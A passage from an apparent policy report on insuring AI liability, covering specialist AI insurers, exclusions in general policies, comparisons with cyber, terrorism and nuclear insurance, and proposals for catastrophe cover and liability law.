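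Three newer firms sell broader liability cover. Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla AI (2026) lists defamation by AI, wrong decisions by AI agents and damage to other people's property among the covered losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Fortune (2025) reports that it combines a safety standard, audits against it and insurance priced by how safe the system is. Testudo, whose lawsuit data appeared in the Gallagher study, offers up to $9.25 million, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*.

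All three are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies while other insurers supply the capital. Armilla AI names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex as backers, and Atrium, QBE and Apollo back Testudo. Established insurers are therefore willing to risk some money on AI claims.

In September 2026, Beazley added cover for voluntary AI shutdowns and regulatory penalties (Recamara, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*, 2026), and the insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). Cowbell will sell a separate AI policy to smaller US businesses from 1 January 2027. It may cover bodily injury and property damage that result from relying on AI output, as well as claims of algorithmic discrimination (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability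 Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026).

A manufacturer with both the ISO and Berkley exclusions could use these policies for three of the four claims described earlier. Armilla's covers the AI-written libel, and Cowbell's may cover the injured technician and the rejected job applicants. For the shareholder suit, the company would still need a D&O policy without Berkley's exclusion, because Leung and colleagues found no AI product advertised as covering claims that a company oversold its AI to investors.

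Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest businesses will need coverage limits roughly 10 to 100 times higher than those now available. They describe current policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

According to Hinton's account of the RAND report, no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market by September 2026. The filing counts therefore include the exclusions but not the policies that could replace the lost cover. Buyers of non-admitted policies usually have less protection if the insurer fails.

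None of these products has a published claims record, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. An insurer can misprice a risk for several years before claims reveal the mistake. The policies prove that some insurers will cover AI risk, but it is too early to know whether they have priced it correctly.

### Is AI becoming easier to insure?

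Trout and colleagues report that harmful incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Each year, their index of incidents doubled and their index of use grew 4.5-fold, so over two years incidents quadrupled and use rose about twentyfold. AIUC, which employs the lead author and sells AI insurance, built both indexes. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different events.

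Even if incidents per use have really declined, an insurer's payouts depend on the total number of incidents. On these figures, a client whose AI use grows twentyfold would have four times as many incidents, and a premium based on revenue or headcount would not reflect most of the increase. Trout and colleagues suggest tying premiums to AI use, as some car insurers tie them to mileage.

The worst losses seem to be growing. A typical case in 2022 was Air Canada's chatbot inventing a discount. By 2025 and 2026, families were suing AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues think these cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. If rare, very large claims come to make up most of the total losses, insurers will need more capital for the same average loss, as they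 do with correlated claims.

Adverse selection could push prices up further. If an insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one, it has to charge both the same, and the careful company may decide the policy is a bad deal. The insurer is left with the worse risks and has to raise its price again. The differences between AI systems are large enough for this to matter. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from comparable models by different developers, the results varied widely, apparently because the developers used different safeguards. Audits and technical tests can reveal such differences. AIUC sells both the audit standard and the insurance, so it benefits if insurers accept this argument, but the argument holds for any competent auditor.

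The most awkward of these problems is how quickly the technology changes. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Claims data from last year's agents may therefore be of little use in predicting losses from this year's. Insurers usually handle a new risk by starting with low limits and raising them as claims data accumulate, but this may work poorly if the data go out of date so quickly.

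The most common type of problem also differs between the available records. Hinton reports that 60% of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. In a separate database of 713 incidents, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes. An underwriter can't learn much from either set about how often a manufacturer's chatbot will injure someone.

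Insurers have covered risks with little data before. Trout and colleagues point to early nuclear power, where insurers estimated one serious incident about every 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time had given a figure of one in 20,000 years. The insurers relied on engineers and site inspections because they had almost no claims to study. Insurers of AI could use technical tests in the same way, although an AI agent may change during the policy year, whereas a reactor design stays the same for decades.

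### Other reasons to exclude AI

The simplest alternative explanation is the one insurers themselves give, that they never charged for AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that didn't mention AI. Piers Tuggey, head of cyber at Chaucer, said in February 2026 that insurers need to keep new exposures from distorting "coverage lines they were never designed or priced to absorb". Chaucer paired its own cyber and technology policies with Armilla's AI policy, which has a separate limit of at least $25 million. This moved the AI losses into a policy with its own price, which Chaucer would be unlikely to back if it thought the losses were uninsurable.

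Insurers also sort risks into specialist policies for convenience. Car accidents are insurable, but a CGL policy excludes most of them because businesses buy separate motor insurance. AI losses are harder to sort. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI loss scenarios involving different policies, but didn't say which policy would pay in each. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) likewise argues that the risks of AI agents don't fit neatly into the existing types of insurance. Many insurers are therefore removing AI from general policies before the industry has settled which policies should cover it, and a business can lose cover in the meantime even if the loss is insurable.

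Caution is another plausible reason, and it is consistent with the small limits on sale. Armilla and Testudo have both raised their limits, as one would expect if insurers were gaining confidence. But if claims data keep going out of date, insurers may always remain cautious. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a market exit with no clear path back.

If AI risk were uninsurable, the specialists' backers should withdraw after the first large claims, and new insurers should stay away. Insurers were still launching products through late 2026, but large claims may not have arrived yet, so this is only modest evidence against the view that AI risk is uninsurable.

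The wording of the exclusions is more telling, and suggests that insurers mainly want to stop giving away cover they haven't priced. CG 40 48 removes cover for even a single AI-written libel, and Berkley's form does the same for a single biased hiring decision. An insurer worried mainly about correlated losses would exclude failures at a model provider that affect many clients at once. Fear of correlated losses probably plays some part, since insurers filed many of the exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, and a blanket exclusion is the easy choice for an insurer that can't tell a shared failure from an isolated one. Leung and colleagues predict that if correlation is the real constraint, insurers will first exclude provider failures or cap the total they pay for any one of them.

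## Earlier exclusions and the consequences for liability law and AI governance

Insurers have excluded new risks from ordinary policies before, as they did with cyber attacks, terrorism and nuclear accidents. Some form of cover came back each time, but how it came back and how much of the loss it covered differed a good deal.

### Cyber, terrorism and nuclear power

Cyber risk is the closest parallel for ordinary businesses. In the 2010s, insurers discovered that their property and liability policies exposed them to cyber losses they had never priced. ISO published CGL exclusions for data breaches in 2014, and a separate market for cyber policies developed alongside them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how cyber insurers started with limited policies full of exclusions and slowly expanded coverage.

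Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced their risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. That low figure is weaker evidence of good pricing than it looks, because much of the NotPetya loss fell on property policies. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies.

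A few years later, a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The market survived, but most cyber policies still have low coverage limits or exclude catastrophes.

Like cyber risk, AI risk comes from fast-changing technology that depends on a few suppliers. Cyber insurers had some figures to start from because state laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies don't have to report most AI incidents.

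Terrorism cover disappeared much faster. Before 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that major construction projects and commercial aviation stalled because bank loans often require insurance. In 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and has the federal government pay most of their losses above a set level. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

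Insurers had covered terrorism without charging for it, as they had with AI. They excluded terrorism after a ruinous loss, when airlines and builders had no time to adapt. The AI exclusions have come before any such loss and take effect as each policy renews, so a sudden freeze is less likely. It is still possible, because most policies don't mention AI and a large loss could make insurers withdraw all at once. For this reason, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude AI catastrophes now.

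Nuclear power never had ordinary liability cover. Electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't supply enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and added a government backstop. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the cover. Today the pool pays roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and reactor owners collectively owe about $13 billion more. Beyond that, victims depend on the government. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the liability cap limits compensation without limiting the harm.

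After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to cover their plants. Its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) reports that the institute once showed a utility's board the warnings that its chief executive and chief operating officer had ignored, which led to both being fired.

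The nuclear precedent fits the few companies that build frontier models, whose worst accidents would also be rare and enormous, but it is a poor fit for a manufacturer that uses a chatbot. Even for developers, the comparison has limits, because a reactor has one operator, while an AI accident may involve the model's developer, a software company that built on the model and the business that used it. The government can also refuse a licence to an uninsured reactor operator, but nobody needs a licence to run a model they have downloaded.

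After earlier exclusions, private insurers restored cover without government help only for cyber risk, where most losses are small compared with the insurers' capital. They will probably do the same for AI-written libel, but probably not for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

### How insurance can make a company careful

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm by making it pay for the harm it causes. Insurance weakens that incentive by moving the cost to the insurer. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful companies less, inspecting them, or refusing to cover those without basic safeguards. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work this way without liability. If the law doesn't make a company pay for a harm, its liability insurer has no reason to consider that harm when setting premiums.

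Insurance can improve on liability alone when a company is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that chance.

| | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to the uninsured company | Premium for full cover, priced by risk |
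|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $5 million | $0.2 million | $5 million |
| With the safeguard | $2.5 million | $0.1 million | $2.5 million |
| Saving | $2.5 million | $0.1 million | $2.5 million |

Society gains $2.5 million from a $1 million safeguard, but the uninsured company gains only $0.1 million, because it can never lose more than it owns. It won't buy the safeguard. If the law requires full insurance and the insurer prices the risk correctly, the company saves $2.5 million in premiums and buys it. (The premiums in the table leave out the insurer's costs and profit.)

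The mandate has this effect only if the required coverage limit is large. With a $50 million limit, about the most that specialist AI insurers advertise, the safeguard would save the company only $0.35 million in premiums and its own expected losses. The limit would have to reach about $180 million before the safeguard paid for itself.

The insurer also has to notice the safeguard. If it charges $5 million with or without the safeguard, the company saves nothing by being careful, and full insurance has removed even the small incentive the company had before.

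Cost is the other difficulty. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they would charge AI developers 6–10% of the limit for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and that little cover would be available much above $500 million. At those rates, full cover in the example would cost $30–50 million a year, which is more than the company owns and six to ten times the expected harm. Requiring cover at that price would force some businesses to close even though their benefits outweigh their risks.

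The number of AI companies that are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In a 2025 paper, Trout examines whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, but many start-ups could not, based on their mid-2025 finances. The result surprised Trout, who had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. For the largest developers, Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share, on safety research that benefits rivals as much as the company paying for it, and on founders' overconfidence. Small firms that build products on other companies' models are much closer to being judgment-proof.

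### What the exclusions take away

Exclusions most clearly hurt people with claims against companies that can't pay in full themselves. If a company with $20 million in assets and a $10 million liability policy faces a $25 million judgment, the victim can collect all of it when the policy covers the claim. If the policy excludes the claim, the victim can collect at most $20 million, and probably less, because the company must then pay its own lawyers too.

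Liability exclusions hurt victims less when their own insurance covers the injury. The law professor Mark Geistfeld notes, in an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, that businesses' liability insurance routinely pays for injuries that victims' own policies, such as health insurance, already cover. But a rejected job applicant or a defamed rival is unlikely to have a policy for the loss.

Exclusions affect safety less than they first appear to. Insurers that didn't price AI risk charged careful and careless users the same premium, so silent cover gave companies almost no reason to take care and, if anything, protected them from their own mistakes. A company with an exclusion has to pay for those mistakes itself, up to the value of its assets, and so should be more careful than before. For losses above that value, it has little incentive to take care with or without the exclusion.

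Silent cover had some potential as a means of governing AI. Insurers raise premiums after claims, and an insurer that kept paying for chatbot errors would eventually ask policyholders about their chatbots. Exclusions end that process in ordinary policies, so whether insurers learn to supervise AI now depends mostly on the specialist market.

Customers could help that market develop. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which nearly all major oil ports require to carry liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to it, Iran's exports plummeted. Large companies already expect AI suppliers to carry general liability and cyber policies, according to Trout's 2025 paper. But a customer who asks only for proof of a CGL policy may not notice that it excludes generative AI. If customers specifically asked for AI cover, suppliers would have to find an insurer willing to assess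 their systems.

### Do insurers reduce risk?

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site but not an official OECD view, opposes blanket exclusions. It recommends that insurers cover AI on condition that clients test and document their systems and plan for incidents. This approach is based on cyber insurance, where applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and pay less if the answers are good.

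Schwarcz and Wolff studied the same market and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the questionnaires miss technical details, such as how a company has configured its encryption, so insurers base most premiums on revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security therefore gets little reduction in its premium. Insurers could inspect more closely, but clients dislike it and can switch to a less demanding rival. Insurers also learn less from claims than they could, because the lawyers they send after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record helps a plaintiff.

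Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI risks to be even harder, because there is little agreement on which safeguards work. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

The OECD.AI article also cites the 2008 financial crisis, when some insurers guaranteed mortgage securities they couldn't assess and then needed bailouts. That history seems to be more an argument for exclusions than against them, because an insurer that can't assess a risk does less damage by excluding it than by covering it at the wrong price.

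Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and now agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also says that insurers' worries made multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations. In the earlier example, a flat $5 million premium wouldn't reward the safeguard, but it would make the company consider whether the activity was worth $5 million a year.

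This is a reasonable argument that insurance limits risky activity, but it involves conceding much of the argument about care. Nuclear power provides better evidence that insurers can improve care. The insurers' pool adjusts each plant's premium after inspecting it, and its ratings broadly agree with the regulator's reports. The pool has a monopoly on the liability cover that operators must buy, so no rival can win clients by inspecting less. Sellers of ordinary AI policies have thousands of potential clients and many competitors, so their position is much closer to that of cyber insurers.

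Both sides want governments to require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators themselves to collect data on AI incidents. With cyber incidents, regulators waited two decades for insurers to do it.

### Liability law at the end of 2026

No law in the US or the EU appears to impose a general duty on AI developers or deployers to carry liability insurance. The developer laws in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), such as those in Illinois and New York, mainly concern safety and transparency. California's SB 53 also relies on reporting, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. California does require companies that test self-driving cars to show $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The EU's AI Act requires the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems to carry insurance, but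 not the companies that build or use those systems.

American victims therefore rely mainly on ordinary injury law, which usually requires them to prove negligence or a defective product. Several proposals would make suing easier.

- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and deployers, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.
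- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported it in October).
- A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect, and would exempt the businesses that use their models.

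Senators from both parties called in September for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

None of these proposals appears to have become law. If Congress expands liability while insurers exclude AI, companies will owe more damages that their insurance doesn't cover. That would make large, solvent companies more careful, but it would have little effect on the company with $20 million in assets unless Congress also required insurance.

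Stricter liability could also give insurers more reason to prevent accidents. Under a negligence rule, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by industry practice. Trout warns that an insurer covering a whole industry could then save money by keeping industry standards low. If the company has to pay regardless of fault, the insurer saves more by preventing accidents.

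The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects whether or not they were negligent. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, with no cap on total liability. It doesn't require manufacturers to buy liability insurance.

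Of the four claims against the manufacturer described earlier, only the injured technician's resembles a claim under the directive, which doesn't cover defamation, discrimination or investors' losses. For physical injuries, the directive increases the need for the kind of cover that CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 remove. Those forms amend American policies, which normally don't cover suits in European courts, so the size of the coverage gap in Europe depends on whether insurers there adopt similar exclusions. A companion AI Liability Directive would have helped people harmed by AI in cases outside product liability, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

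### Losses too large for private insurers

The new exclusions change little for catastrophes, because the economy was already largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout observes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays for any one error.

Trout (2025) proposes requiring each of the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They couldn't buy it from a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout prefers this to a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million, under which insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves. Since insurers are unlikely to sell $2 billion of catastrophe cover, Trout intends the mandate to push developers into forming a mutual. If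 they refused, the government could force insurers to create a pool.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Trout both work for the AI insurer AIUC. A mutual with a handful of members can't spread a huge loss very far. Trout accepts this and expects the benefit to come from members inspecting one another. Nuclear operators do this successfully, but when they started, most were regional monopolies with little to fear from each other. AI developers would have to show their weaknesses to direct competitors.

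Trout and colleagues would add catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, so they would add little. Above roughly $50 billion, where private cover almost runs out, the government would have to pay.

A government that expects to pay could charge for the risk in advance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory fee each time a developer trains a very large model. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. Respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee. The fees could fund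 safety research.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* favours punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed them for smaller accidents that suggest a company also risked an uninsurable one. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely related the two risks were, and that companies might respond by hiring better lawyers. The fee has the advantage of being charged before any accident, but it depends on a survey method that nobody has tried on a problem like this.

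No institution can insure against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Trout notes that even governments would be judgment-proof in that case. A fee or compulsory inspection could still reduce the risk, because both take effect while an AI company can still change what it builds.
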